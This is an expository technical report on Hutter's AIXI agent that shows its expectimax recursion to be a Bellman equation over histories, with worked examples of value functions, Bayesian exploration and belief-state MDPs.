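# AIXI's expectimax planning and the value functions of reinforcement learning

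## What are AIXI and a value function?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that begins with no knowledge of its environment and always takes the action with the highest expected total reward. The expectation covers every environment that a computer program could produce and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000.

A value function assigns to each situation the total reward an agent can expect from then on if it behaves in a given way. In 1957, long before AIXI, the mathematician Richard Bellman published the equations that value functions satisfy. Reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning concerned with learning from rewards, relies heavily on these functions. AIXI's definition also contains one, and both AIXI and reinforcement learning describe an agent and an environment that take turns.

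### Actions, percepts and histories

In cycle k the agent outputs an action, a_k. The environment then returns a percept e_k = (o_k, r_k), where o_k is an observation and r_k is a reward, a single number. For a chess program, the action is a move and the observation is the opponent's reply; the reward could be 1 for the move that wins the game and 0 for every other move. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) models the agent and the environment as two Turing machines, which are idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. Each machine writes on the tape that the other reads, and each also has a private work tape.

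The history h = a_1 e_1 … a_{k−1} e_{k−1} is the full record before cycle k. A policy π maps each possible history to the next action, or to a probability for each action. The environment is a probability distribution μ, and μ(e_k | h a_k) is the probability of percept e_k after history h and action a_k. This probability may depend on anything in the past, but not on future actions.

In Hutter's account, μ can represent either a truly random environment or a deterministic one whose identity the agent doesn't know. The formulas are the same in both cases. AIXI depends on this because it treats its own ignorance as if it were chance.

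The agent's aim is a large return, the sum of future rewards r_k + … + r_m, where the lifetime m is the last cycle that counts. Its value is the expectation of that sum:

V_μ^π(h) = expected r_k + … + r_m, given history h, with actions from π and percepts from μ.

V_μ*(h) is the highest value that any policy attains. To keep all of this finite, Hutter assumes finitely many actions and percepts, bounded rewards and a finite m. He also explains that the whole sum matters because, if only the next reward counted, a chess program with the rewards above would have no basis for choosing between opening moves, and even a finer-grained reward for captured pieces would produce very bad chess.

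### Value functions in a Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning textbooks mostly use a narrower class of environment, the Markov decision process (MDP). The agent observes a state s, and the next state and reward depend only on s and the action a, so a policy needs only the current state as input. Two functions describe the whole environment: P(s′|s,a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s,a,s′), the reward for that transition.

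An MDP may run forever, so a plain sum of rewards could be infinite. The usual remedy is discounting, which gives later rewards less weight. The return becomes r_1 + γr_2 + γ²r_3 + …, where γ is the discount factor and 0 ≤ γ < 1.

For a fixed policy π, the value V^π(s) is the expected return from state s. The action value Q^π(s,a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a now, whatever π would have chosen, and follows π from then on. The Bellman equations tie the two together:

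V^π(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Q^π(s,a)

Q^π(s,a) = Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γV^π(s′)]

In words, the value of a state is the average of its action values, and an action value is the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows. For the best policy, a maximum takes the place of the average over actions:

V*(s) = max_a Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γV*(s′)]

Q*(s,a) = Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γ max_a′ Q*(s′,a′)]

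To illustrate the equations, suppose a factory machine is either good or worn. Running a good machine earns 7 and leaves it good or worn with equal probability. Running a worn machine earns 1 and leaves it worn. A repair earns nothing and always leaves the machine good. Let γ be 0.8.

The policy that always runs the machine has a value V in the worn state that satisfies V = 1 + 0.8V, so V = 5. In the good state, V = 7 + 0.8(½V + ½·5), so V = 15. Repairing a worn machine once and then returning to this policy has value 0 + 0.8·15 = 12. This is more than 5, so always running the machine is not the best policy. The best policy runs a good machine and repairs a worn one. Its values are 25 in the good state and 20 in the worn state, and they satisfy the equation for V*, since 7 + 0.8(½·25 + ½·20) = 25 and 0.8·25 = 20.

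| State | V if the agent always runs it | V* | Q* for running | Q* for repairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 15 | 25 | 25 | 20 |
| Worn | 5 | 20 | 17 | 20 |

For γ below 1, the equation for V* has exactly one solution, according to *Markov Decision Processes with the Expected Reward Criterion*, a short exposition from the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. One can approach it by starting with any values, putting them into the right-hand side, and repeating with the result. Starting from zero, the machine's values become 7 and 1, then 10.2 and 5.6, and eventually approach 25 and 20. The first round counts only the next reward, so running the worn machine looks better than repairing it, but from the second round on, repairing it looks better.

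An agent that knows Q* can choose between the actions in the table by comparing 17 with 20, whereas one that knows only V* also needs P and R to work out where each action leads. An agent can therefore learn action values from experience without a model of the environment, as the algorithm Q-learning does.

### Weighting every program by its length

The calculation for the machine used known probabilities. AIXI is a proposal for the case where μ is unknown. Its treatment of the unknown is based on a general method for predicting sequences that Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s.

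Solomonoff's method starts from a universal Turing machine U, one that can run any program. Feed it random bits from a fair coin. Each bit has probability ½, so a particular program p of length ℓ(p) comes up with probability 2^−ℓ(p). The prior probability of a sequence x is the probability that the machine's output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p), summed over all programs p whose output on U begins with x.

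(Hutter writes ξ for both this prior and the version with actions below, so this report uses M for this one.) A string of a million ones has a very short program and therefore a high prior probability. A typical random string has a tiny probability because it has no program much shorter than itself. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program for x. That program alone contributes 2^−K(x) to M(x), so M(x) is at least that large.

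The predicted probability that symbol b follows x is M(xb)/M(x). Solomonoff proved that these predictions approach the true probabilities whenever the true distribution μ is computable. For binary sequences, the expected squared prediction errors sum over all time to at most ½ ln 2 · K(μ) plus a constant. If the shortest description of μ is 1,000 bits long, the total is at most about 347 plus the constant. Because the total is finite, the errors must shrink towards zero.

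An agent also acts, and its actions are not something for it to predict. Hutter therefore lets the programs read them as input. An environment program q takes in the actions a_1 … a_k and puts out the percepts e_1 … e_k, with each percept printed before the program reads the next action. The mixture environment ξ is

ξ(e_1 … e_k | a_1 … a_k) = Σ 2^−ℓ(q), summed over all programs q that answer a_1 … a_k with e_1 … e_k.

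AIXI learns by Bayes' rule. After each percept, it discards the programs that would have produced a different one, and the rest keep their relative weights. Suppose there were only three programs. One, 2 bits long, always gives a reward of 1. The other two are 3 bits long; one gives 1 for going left and 0 for going right, and the other does the reverse. Their weights are ¼, ⅛ and ⅛. At the start, the probability of a reward for going right is (¼ + ⅛)/½ = ¾. Now the agent goes left and receives 1. This eliminates the program that gives a reward only for going right, so the probability of a reward for going right falls to ¼ ÷ (¼ + ⅛) = ⅔, even though the agent has not yet gone right.

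The same mixture has a second form, in which the components are probabilistic environments ν with prior weights w_ν, for instance 2^−K(ν). The factory machine, with its even chance of wearing out, would be one such ν among infinitely many. A percept then rarely rules an environment out altogether; it shifts the weights:

new w_ν = old w_ν × ν(e_k | h a_k) / ξ(e_k | h a_k).

An environment gains weight if it gave the percept a higher probability than the mixture did. (Strictly, the probabilities in ξ can sum to less than one, because some programs stop producing output.) As with sequences, ξ's predictions converge to those of a computable μ along the agent's actual history. Hutter points out that this convergence is not enough to prove that the agent's behaviour also becomes optimal.

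### AIXI as the best policy in ξ

AIXI is the policy π that maximises V_ξ^π, the value in the mixture environment ξ. When the environment μ is known, Hutter calls the best policy AIμ. Replacing μ with ξ in the definition of AIμ gives AIXI. Written out cycle by cycle, the maximisation becomes expectimax, which alternates between maximising over actions and averaging over percepts.

The definition leaves open the choice of universal Turing machine and the choice of a lifetime or, in its place, a discount function. The machine determines the program lengths, and changing it alters them by at most a constant, though the constant can be large.

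Hutter introduced AIXI in a 2000 paper and treated it fully in his 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. A textbook by Hutter, David Quarel and Elliot Catt, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, followed in 2024. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written by a Google DeepMind group that includes Hutter, explains the sense in which AIXI is optimal. No other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior, though AIXI does not collect the most reward in every environment. Its optimality on average is true almost by definition, because AIXI is the policy that maximises that average. The more substantial point is how broad the class of environments is, since they need not be Markovian or have rules that stay fixed over time.

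No computer can run AIXI, because ξ cannot be computed exactly. If μ is known and computable, and the numbers of actions, percepts and cycles are finite, an algorithm can find the best policy, however long it takes. But ξ is a sum over all programs, and no algorithm can tell in general whether a program that has printed nothing so far ever will. Running more programs for longer gives estimates that approach the sum from below, but we can never know how close they are. AIXI therefore serves as an ideal, an upper limit on what an agent could do with unlimited computation. Genewein and colleagues compare its role to that of thermodynamics, which does not provide a recipe for a modern combustion engine, and concede that theories of this kind have not been the main driver of modern AI.

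### Three meanings of "reinforcement learning"

Whether AIXI counts as reinforcement learning depends on what the term means, and people use it for at least three things.

"Reinforcement learning" can mean a problem, a definition of the best solution to that problem, or a family of algorithms. In the problem, an agent has to collect as much reward as it can from an environment that it knows only by interacting with it. The definition specifies which policy is optimal but not how to find it. The algorithms, such as Q-learning, use experience and limited computation to improve a policy or an estimate of values.

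Hutter uses "reinforcement learning" in all three senses. He introduces the aim of maximising reward with the words "This is called reinforcement learning", which refers to the problem. He describes AIXI as an "optimal reinforcement learning agent", which refers to a definition, since nobody can run AIXI. He also complains that reinforcement learning algorithms work only in restricted domains, handle exploration badly and are prone to diverge. Here he means methods that have to run on real computers, and he says that AIXI overcomes their problems except the computational ones.

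The term "value function" can refer to a quantity defined by an MDP or to an algorithm's estimate of that quantity. V* and Q* are definitions, so their values in the factory example are 25, 20 and 17 even if nobody has calculated them. A Q-learning program stores a table of estimates of Q*, which may be wrong. AIXI, like Q*, defines the best behaviour, so comparing it with Q-learning means comparing a definition with a method.

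## How does AIXI's expectimax recursion work?

To turn AIXI's definition into a procedure, Hutter first works out how AIμ, which knows the true environment μ, chooses each action, and then replaces μ with ξ. He claims no novelty for the AIμ part, which he describes as the essence of sequential decision theory in a new form. He writes y for actions and x for percepts, while the formulas below use a and e.

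### Working back from the last cycle

Suppose that the history so far is h and the agent now takes action a. The environment returns a percept e, which includes a reward r, and the history grows to hae. The value of taking a is therefore an expectation over percepts:

Q_μ*(h,a) = Σ_e μ(e|ha) [r + V_μ*(hae)]

The agent is free to choose a, so the value before the action is a maximum:

V_μ*(h) = max_a Q_μ*(h,a)

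After the last cycle m, no further rewards count:

V_μ*(h) = 0 if h already contains m cycles.

Hutter writes V for both quantities and distinguishes them only by whether the history in the brackets ends with an action. The letter Q for the value after an action follows Aslanides and Everitt (2018), in *AIXI Tutorial Part II*. Substituting the first equation into the second gives the whole recursion in one formula:

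V_μ*(h) = max_a Σ_e μ(e|ha) [r + V_μ*(hae)]

V appears on both sides of the definition, but the recursion ends because the history on the right is always one cycle longer than the one on the left, and at m cycles the value is 0. The calculation therefore works backwards, starting with all histories that have one cycle left, where only one reward remains. It uses those values for histories with two cycles left, and so on back to the present. The agent then takes the action with the highest Q_μ*, receives an actual percept, and goes on to the next cycle.

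The possible histories form a tree that branches once for each action at the agent's moves and once for each percept at the environment's moves. With two actions and two percepts, every cycle multiplies the number of paths by four, so ten cycles give 1,048,576 paths. Hutter envisions an agent that would run for about 2^32 cycles, with 2^65536 combinations of action and percept in each one. No computer could search such a tree, so practical agents sample parts of it.

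### Why the maxima and sums must alternate

Hutter also writes the recursion out as a single line. For two cycles, the recursion is

V_μ* = max_{a_1} Σ_{e_1} μ(e_1|a_1) [r_1 + max_{a_2} Σ_{e_2} μ(e_2|a_1 e_1 a_2) r_2]

The reward r_1 does not depend on a_2 or e_2, and the probabilities of the possible e_2 add up to one. We can therefore move r_1 inside the inner sum without changing anything. The two probabilities then multiply to the probability of both percepts together:

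V_μ* = max_{a_1} Σ_{e_1} max_{a_2} Σ_{e_2} (r_1 + r_2) μ(e_1 e_2|a_1 a_2)

The same steps work for any number of cycles. In cycle k, the agent's action is

a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_{e_k} max_{a_{k+1}} Σ_{e_{k+1}} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_k + … + r_m) μ(e_k … e_m | h, a_k … a_m)

where "arg max" means the action that attains the maximum. Each path through the tree contributes its total reward multiplied by its probability. This is expectimax, which *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) presents as the natural adaptation of minimax search to environments that involve chance. A chess program that uses minimax takes the maximum over its own moves and the minimum over its opponent's, because it expects the opponent to do its worst. Expectimax has an average in place of the minimum, since the environment need not be hostile.

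The maxima and sums must be in chronological order because an action may depend on the percepts before it but not on those after it. When a maximum is to the right of a sum, the maximizing action can differ for each percept in that sum.

Suppose a pack of cards is half red and half black. In the first cycle the agent sees a card, and in the second it names the card's colour and gets a reward of 1 if it is right. In chronological order, the maximum over names comes after the sum over colours, so the agent can name the colour it saw, and the value is 1. If we moved all the maxima to the front, the agent would have to fix its whole sequence of actions before seeing the card. Any fixed answer is right half the time, so the value would be ½.

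The opposite error is also possible. If the agent instead has to name the colour before it sees the card, the true value is ½, but putting the sum over colours before the maximum over names gives 1, as if the agent could see the card in advance.

A fixed sequence of actions is good enough only when the agent can predict every percept from its own actions, as it can if μ is a deterministic program that the agent knows. Hutter treats this case first and remarks that the unrealistic assumption makes the whole problem trivial.

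### Where learning enters

For an agent that doesn't know μ, we replace μ by ξ:

V_ξ*(h) = max_a Σ_e ξ(e|ha) [r + V_ξ*(hae)]

The formula has no extra term for learning. To see where the learning happens, we need to look at ξ(e|ha), the probability of the next percept given the history. It is the probability of the old percepts and the new one together, divided by the probability of the old percepts alone. Since ξ is a weighted sum of environments ν, this works out as

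ξ(e|ha) = Σ_ν w_ν(h) ν(e|ha)

Here w_ν(h) is the weight of ν after the agent has applied Bayes' rule to every percept in h.

Most histories in the tree haven't happened. At each of these histories, the weights are the ones the agent would have if it got there. So when the agent evaluates an action, it takes into account what it might learn from the result and how it would use that knowledge in later cycles.

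Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, puts all of AIXI into one line:

a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_{e_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} [r_k + … + r_m] Σ_q 2^−ℓ(q)

The last sum is the definition of ξ applied to the agent's whole life, from cycle 1 to cycle m, so it includes the actual past. Strictly, one should divide by the probability of the past to get a conditional probability. The divisor is the same for every action the agent could take now, so leaving it out does not change which action is best.

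In their version of the formula, Aslanides and Everitt label the probabilities "Learning" and the rest "Planning". A programmer can also implement learning as a separate step. In *AIXIjs*, a website with demonstrations of AIXI-like agents, Aslanides updates the weights after every percept. But the weights also have to change along the imagined paths during planning, not only between real cycles. The following example shows that holding them constant while planning can alter the agent's choice.

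### An example with two actions

The agent has two actions, S (for "safe") and R (for "risky"), and acts for two cycles. S always gives a reward of 0.5. R always gives a reward of 1 in environment A and 0 in environment B. The agent's prior is 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, and its percepts consist only of the rewards.

We begin with the second cycle, which the agent can reach by three histories:

- It took S and received 0.5. Both environments predicted this, so the weights are still 0.4 and 0.6. S is worth 0.5 and R is worth 0.4, so the agent would choose S. The value is 0.5.
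- It took R and received 1. Only A allows this, so A now has weight 1. S is worth 0.5 and R is worth 1, so the agent would choose R. The value is 1.
- It took R and received 0. Now B has weight 1. S is worth 0.5 and R is worth 0, so the agent would choose S. The value is 0.5.

For the first cycle, we add the immediate reward to these values and average:

Q_ξ*(S) = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0

Q_ξ*(R) = 0.4 · (1 + 1) + 0.6 · (0 + 0.5) = 1.1

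The complete tree looks like this:

```
Start: A 0.4, B 0.6                      max(1.0, 1.1) = 1.1
|
+-- S, worth 1.0
|     +-- reward 0.5 (prob. 1):   A 0.4, B 0.6   max(0.5, 0.4) = 0.5
|
+-- R, worth 1.1
      +-- reward 1   (prob. 0.4): A 1,   B 0     max(0.5, 1)   = 1
      +-- reward 0   (prob. 0.6): A 0,   B 1     max(0.5, 0)   = 0.5
```

The agent therefore starts with R, although S has the higher expected reward in the first cycle (0.5 against 0.4). Trying R loses 0.1 on average, but it reveals which environment the agent is in. That raises the expected reward of the second cycle from 0.5 to 0.4 · 1 + 0.6 · 0.5 = 0.7, a gain of 0.2, which is larger than the loss. The agent explores because doing so gives the highest expected total reward, without the explicit bonus or random actions that many reinforcement learning algorithms need in order to explore.

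Suppose the agent kept its weights at 0.4 and 0.6 throughout the tree. After R, it would still expect only 0.4 from taking R again, so it would plan to take S next. Starting with R would then be worth 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, and the agent would start with S. It would in effect treat the two payments from R as independent, with a probability of 0.4 · 0.4 = 0.16 that R pays 1 twice in a row. In ξ this probability is 0.4, because a single unknown fact decides both payments.

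Maximising over fixed sequences also leads to S. The sequence SS is worth 1.0, SR and RS are worth 0.9 each, and RR is worth 0.8. No fixed sequence lets the agent repeat R if it yields a reward and switch to S if it doesn't.

Whether the agent explores depends on the prior probability p of environment A and the number n of cycles left. If the agent tries R at once and then uses what it has learned, it can expect a total reward of p · n + (1 − p) · 0.5 · (n − 1). If it always takes S, it gets 0.5 · n. Trying R is better when p is greater than 1/(n + 1). This threshold is ½ with one cycle left, ⅓ with two, and 1/11 with ten. Below the threshold, the agent always takes S and never finds out about R, even if it is in environment A.

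Aslanides and Everitt show a similar effect in a maze, where an agent explores efficiently at first but then settles for a locally optimal policy. They explain that its planning horizon is too short for further exploration to appear worthwhile.

The example is a small bandit problem, in which someone repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payouts. The traditional Bayesian approach is to put a prior on the unknown probabilities and maximise the expected sum of rewards, and researchers widely regard the exact solution as optimal. Hutter draws the same comparison and suggests that AIXI "may also be regarded as optimal by construction" in this sense. The comparison is fair, but it also means that AIXI's choices are only as good as its prior. With a prior of 0.3 for A, the agent in the example would have chosen S.

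### Three forms of the same agent

Hutter defines AIμ in three forms. Two are the recursion and the long line of maxima and sums, which he calls the recursive and iterative forms. The third, the functional form, compares whole policies instead of going through the cycles one at a time. If a policy p interacts with a deterministic environment program q until cycle m, V^pq is the sum of the rewards from cycle k to cycle m. The value of p is the weighted average of V^pq over all programs q consistent with the history, and the agent follows the policy with the highest value. For AIXI, the weight of q is 2^−ℓ(q).

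In the example, A and B are the only programs and there are six ways to behave:

| First action | Second action | Total in A | Total in B | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | S | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| S | R | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| R | S | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| R | R | 2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| R | R if the reward was 1, S if it was 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| R | S if the reward was 1, R if it was 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.6 |

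The best policy starts with R and is worth 1.1, as in the tree. The agent considers every possible reaction to the first reward in advance, and the best one is what Bayes' rule would have led to, even though the table contains no Bayesian update.

Hutter states a theorem that, when the agent knows μ, the functional form yields the same actions as the other two forms, provided that the probability of a series of percepts equals the total weight of the programs that would produce it. He gives no proof in this text and refers to his earlier paper and his book.

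A policy assigns one action to each history, and the choice for one history does not restrict the choice for another. In the table, the agent can pick its best reply to a reward of 1 and its best reply to a reward of 0 separately, and together they make up the best policy that starts with R. The maximum over whole policies can therefore be split into one maximum for each history, which Aslanides calls the distributive property of maxima and sums.

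The forms require very different amounts of computation. With two actions, two percepts and five cycles, the tree has 1,024 paths, but there are 2^31 policies, or about two billion. Hutter therefore prefers the recursive and iterative forms for explicit calculations and uses the functional form for theory, particularly for a version of AIXI with limited computing time.

The functional form also makes it easier to ask whether the agent will stick to its plan. The agent selects a policy in every cycle, and its new choice could conflict with the old one. Hutter notes that if the lifetime m is fixed, the agent takes the same actions as the single policy that was best at the start. If the horizon moves forward with the agent, the actions can differ.

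The agreement between the recursive and iterative forms depends on moving r_1 inside the later sum, which requires the probabilities of the next percept to add up to one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives this as the reason the two forms coincide for a known μ. Hutter extends his theorem to ξ, but the probabilities ξ assigns can add up to less than one. *On the Computability of AIXI* later showed that the two forms can then lead to different actions.

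## Is the expectimax recursion a Bellman equation?

It is, if we take the whole history as the state. Here are Bellman's equation for the best policy in an MDP and the recursion for AIXI's values:

V*(s) = max_a Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γV*(s′)]

V_ξ*(h) = max_a Σ_e ξ(e|ha) [r + V_ξ*(hae)]

Each line adds the next reward to the value one step later, averages that sum over the possible outcomes, and takes the maximum over actions. We can turn the upper line into the lower one just by renaming its parts.

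### The history as the state

| In an MDP | In AIXI's recursion |
|---|---|
| State s | History h |
| Next state s′ | Longer history hae |
| Transition probability P | ξ's probability of the next percept |
| Reward for the transition | r, the reward contained in e |
| Discount factor γ | 1, with a value of 0 after the last cycle m |

After history h and action a, the only possible next states are the histories hae, one for each percept e. The sum over next states is therefore a sum over percepts, and the probability of moving from h to hae is ξ(e|ha). The reward r is part of e, so the new history determines it.

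In an MDP, the next state and reward may depend only on the current state and action. Histories satisfy this automatically, because h contains the entire past. When an MDP ends after a fixed number of cycles, the best action in a state can depend on how many cycles remain. With histories as states, the agent doesn't have to track this separately, because the length of h and the fixed lifetime determine how many cycles are left.

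P sums to one over all next states, but ξ(e|ha) can sum to less than one. To fix this mismatch, we can assign the missing probability to an extra state in which no more rewards arrive. That state contributes 0 to the sum, so the recursion stays the same.

The equation for action values carries over in the same way:

Q_ξ*(h,a) = Σ_e ξ(e|ha) [r + max_a′ Q_ξ*(hae,a′)]

After history h, AIXI takes the action a with the highest Q_ξ*(h,a). An agent with a table of Q* for the factory machine would choose the same way, although AIXI's table would need a row for every possible history. The equations hold for ξ as they do for μ because, as Aslanides remarks, ξ is itself an environment. Like any other environment, it gives a probability for each percept after each history and action.

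Hutter himself describes the main idea of AIXI as replacing the unknown μ in the Bellman equations with ξ, with complete histories as the state space. In his chapter on known environments, which he regards as ordinary sequential decision theory, he matches the parts much as in the table. He adds that, with histories as states, the theory doesn't have to assume that the environment is Markovian, has fixed rules or is fully observable.

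In the same passage, however, he says that every state occurs at most once in the agent's lifetime. For this and other reasons, he finds the long line of maxima and sums more natural than a "pseudo-recursive" Bellman equation. We can see what he means from the factory machine, where

V*(good) = 7 + 0.8(½V*(good) + ½V*(worn)).

V*(good) is on both sides of the equation, so we have to solve for it or approximate it by repeated substitution. In AIXI's recursion, histories only get longer, so no value depends on itself, and we can substitute until only rewards and probabilities are left. But the same is true of an MDP with a fixed last cycle, where the values with n cycles left depend only on those with n − 1 left. Hutter's objection is about which form is more useful, and the identity is still exact.

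### Why the identity saves no work

Bellman's equation saves a lot of computation in an ordinary MDP because many histories lead to the same state. Dynamic programming, the standard method, starts from the last cycle and stores one value per state for each number of cycles left, regardless of how the agent reached that state.

Suppose an agent with four actions and four percepts plans ten cycles ahead. The expectimax tree has (4 · 4)^10 = 16^10 leaves, or about 1.1 trillion. If the environment is a known MDP with four states, and each percept identifies the current state, dynamic programming adds up four terms for each state and action, one for each next state. That makes 64 terms per cycle and 640 for all ten.

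Full tree search and dynamic programming choose the same action. The tree contains about 69 billion histories with one cycle left, but they have only four distinct values, so a full search computes each value about 17 billion times. With twenty cycles, the tree has about 10^24 leaves, while dynamic programming needs 1,280 terms.

If the state is the whole history, different paths can't share a computed value, because only one path leads to each history. Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026) make the same point about decision problems in general in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*. They explain that any process is Markovian if its state is its complete past, but that this choice of state compresses nothing and the resulting Bellman equation is generally intractable.

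Hutter sees no obvious measure of similarity that would let us treat similar histories as one state in every environment, and concludes that the state space cannot be effectively reduced. He has in mind an agent whose percepts are something like video images and whose life is far too short to rely on exact repetitions.

Hutter describes a special case in which the agent can ignore most of the past. If the environment consists of independent episodes, such as separate games of chess, and the agent knows the true environment μ, then its best action depends only on the current episode, and it doesn't need to plan beyond the end of that episode. An agent that doesn't know μ still needs the earlier games, because they are evidence about how the opponent plays.

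### Adding the posterior to the state

To see how much of the past such an agent needs, suppose that every environment ν in the mixture is an MDP with the same states, and that the agent observes the state. One might expect the mixture to be an MDP too, with averaged transition probabilities. But the probability of the next state is

ξ(s′|ha) = Σ_ν w_ν(h) P_ν(s′|s,a)

and although each P_ν depends only on s and a, the weights w_ν(h) depend on the whole history.

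For example, suppose the owner of the factory machine doesn't know how fast it wears out. The chance that a good machine becomes worn in one run is either 0.5 or 0.1, and she considers the two equally likely, so she expects wear in the first run with probability 0.3. If the machine is still good afterwards, the weight of the 0.5 hypothesis falls to about 0.36, and the probability of wear in the next run is about 0.24. If the machine wears out and she repairs it, the weight of that hypothesis rises to 5/6, and the probability of wear in the next run is about 0.43. In both cases the machine is good and she is about to run it, yet the probabilities differ. The current state and action therefore don't determine the probability of wear, so the mixture isn't an MDP over the machine's states.

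We can restore the Markov property by adding the weights to the state. Let the new state be the pair (s, w), where w lists the current weight of every environment. The pair determines the probability of each s′, and Bayes' rule then gives the new weights w′. If the rewards are the same in all the environments, the Bellman equation is

V*(s,w) = max_a Σ_s′ [Σ_ν w_ν P_ν(s′|s,a)] [R(s,a,s′) + γV*(s′,w′)]

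This is a Bayes-adaptive MDP. Rosas and colleagues credit its introduction to Michael Duff, who wrote his doctoral thesis on the subject in 2002.

The list w is an example of a belief state. In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the agent's observations only partly reveal the state. If the agent knows the transition probabilities, it can keep a probability for each hidden state, update these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and plan as if the list of probabilities were the state. A Bayes-adaptive MDP is a POMDP in which the hidden part is the identity of the environment, which never changes.

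The weights alone would not be enough for AIXI's belief state, because its environments need not be MDPs. A program's next output can depend on everything it has read so far, so the belief state would have to include the weight of every program that fits the history and the point each program's computation has reached. This list is infinite, and no computer could determine the weights exactly. In smaller classes of environments, the gain from using a belief state can be large.

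Take the example with a safe action S and a risky action R from the previous section. There are only two environments, so the belief is a single number b, the probability that the agent is in A, where R pays 1. With one cycle left, S is worth 0.5 and R is worth b, so the value is max(0.5, b). With two cycles left, S pays 0.5 and leaves b unchanged. R pays 1 with probability b, which raises the belief to 1, and otherwise pays 0, which lowers it to 0. This gives

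Q*(b,S) = 0.5 + max(0.5, b)

Q*(b,R) = b · (1 + 1) + (1 − b) · (0 + 0.5) = 0.5 + 1.5b

R is better if 1.5b is greater than both 0.5 and b, which is the case whenever b exceeds ⅓.

| Belief b in A | S with two cycles left | R with two cycles left | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | S |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | S |
| ⅓ | 1.0 | 1.0 | Either |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.1 | R |
| 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.4 | R |
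| 1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | R |

The row for 0.4 matches the result of the tree, but the two formulas cover every prior. They also reduce the computation for longer lifetimes. Ten cycles allow 2,047 different histories, but the belief is always the prior, 1 or 0, so the agent needs at most three values per cycle.

The belief also shows why the agent has no reason to delay trying R. If it takes S now and tries R one cycle later, it loses 0.5 in environment A and nothing in B, compared with trying R at once and then continuing with the better action. Waiting therefore lowers its reward by 0.5b on average, and the agent learns nothing in the meantime because S gives the same reward in both environments.

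### Why the environments' own Q* values don't average

Since ξ is an average of environments, it would be convenient if we could find Q* in each environment separately and average the results with the current weights. For a fixed policy π, this is correct:

Q_ξ^π(h,a) = Σ_ν w_ν(h) Q_ν^π(h,a)

This is because the probability of any future course of events under ξ is the weighted average of its probabilities under the environments ν, and the rewards along that course are the same whichever environment produced them. This justifies averaging each policy's totals in A and B, as in the previous section's table of six policies.

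For the best policies, there is only an inequality. Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, proves it for the value at the start:

V_ξ* ≤ Σ_ν w_ν V_ν*

The proof is short. Let π be the best policy in ξ. Its value in ξ is the weighted average of its values in the environments, because π is a single fixed policy. In each environment ν, π can do no better than the best policy for ν, so replacing V_ν^π by V_ν* can only raise the average. If we fix the first action and use the weights after history h, the same argument gives

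Q_ξ*(h,a) ≤ Σ_ν w_ν(h) Q_ν*(h,a)

The difference can be enough to change the agent's choice. With two cycles left and a belief of 0.4 in A, the action values are:

| First action | Q* in A | Q* in B | Weighted average | Q_ξ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| R | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The average overrates S by 0.2, so an agent that went by it would choose S, although R is the best action in ξ. The value 1.5 in A is for taking R in the second cycle, and the value 1.0 in B is for taking S. But S gives a reward of 0.5 in both environments, so the agent cannot tell afterwards which one it is in, and no policy can then take R in A and S in B. After R, the reward reveals the environment, so the agent can continue with the best action for that environment, and the average is exact.

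Averaging the Q* values assumes that the agent will learn the true environment after its next action, whatever that action is, so it has no reason to give up reward for information. In the example, the average for R exceeds the average for S by b − 0.5, however many cycles are left. An agent using these averages would therefore try R only if b were above 0.5, just like an agent that cares only about the next reward. With ten cycles left, it would reject R at b = 0.4, although the correct threshold is 1/11.

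Hutter loosely interprets his inequality to mean that a mixture can never increase performance. If the agent were told at the start which environment it was in, it could expect 0.4 · 2 + 0.6 · 1 = 1.4, but without this information it can expect at most 1.1.

The equation for fixed policies also yields a result about the best policy in ξ. Hutter shows that no other policy can do at least as well in every environment of the class and better in at least one. Such a policy would have a higher weighted average, and therefore a higher value in ξ, than the best policy, which has the highest value by definition. A policy can still do better in some environments if it does worse in others. For example, always taking S earns 0.5 more in B than the best policy in ξ and 1 less in A. Weighted by the prior, the gain is 0.3 and the loss is 0.4. Hutter proves that the weighted gains can never exceed the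 weighted losses. This guarantee is fairly weak because the weights come from the agent's own prior.

### When a summary of the history is enough

The state of a known MDP, the pair (s, w) and the number b each summarise a history and support a Bellman equation if the agent also tracks the number of cycles left. Rosas and colleagues work out what such a summary needs in general. They start from Bellman's principle of optimality, that every later part of an optimal plan must be optimal for the situation it starts from. They derive the recursion from conditions on the environment, the return and the treatment of uncertainty.

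The probabilities of what the environment does next must depend on the past only through the summary and the current action. The agent must also be able to update the summary from its old value, the action and the new observation alone. In a mixture of MDPs, (s, w) meets these conditions, but s alone does not.

The return must consist of one contribution per cycle, and each contribution may depend on the past only through the summary. The return is usually a sum of rewards, but the theorem also allows other ways of combining the contributions, as long as their grouping doesn't affect the result. If an agent received a reward for its tenth visit to a place, the summary would have to include the number of visits so far. Rosas and colleagues mention "reward machines", which handle such cases by adding a record of task progress to the state.

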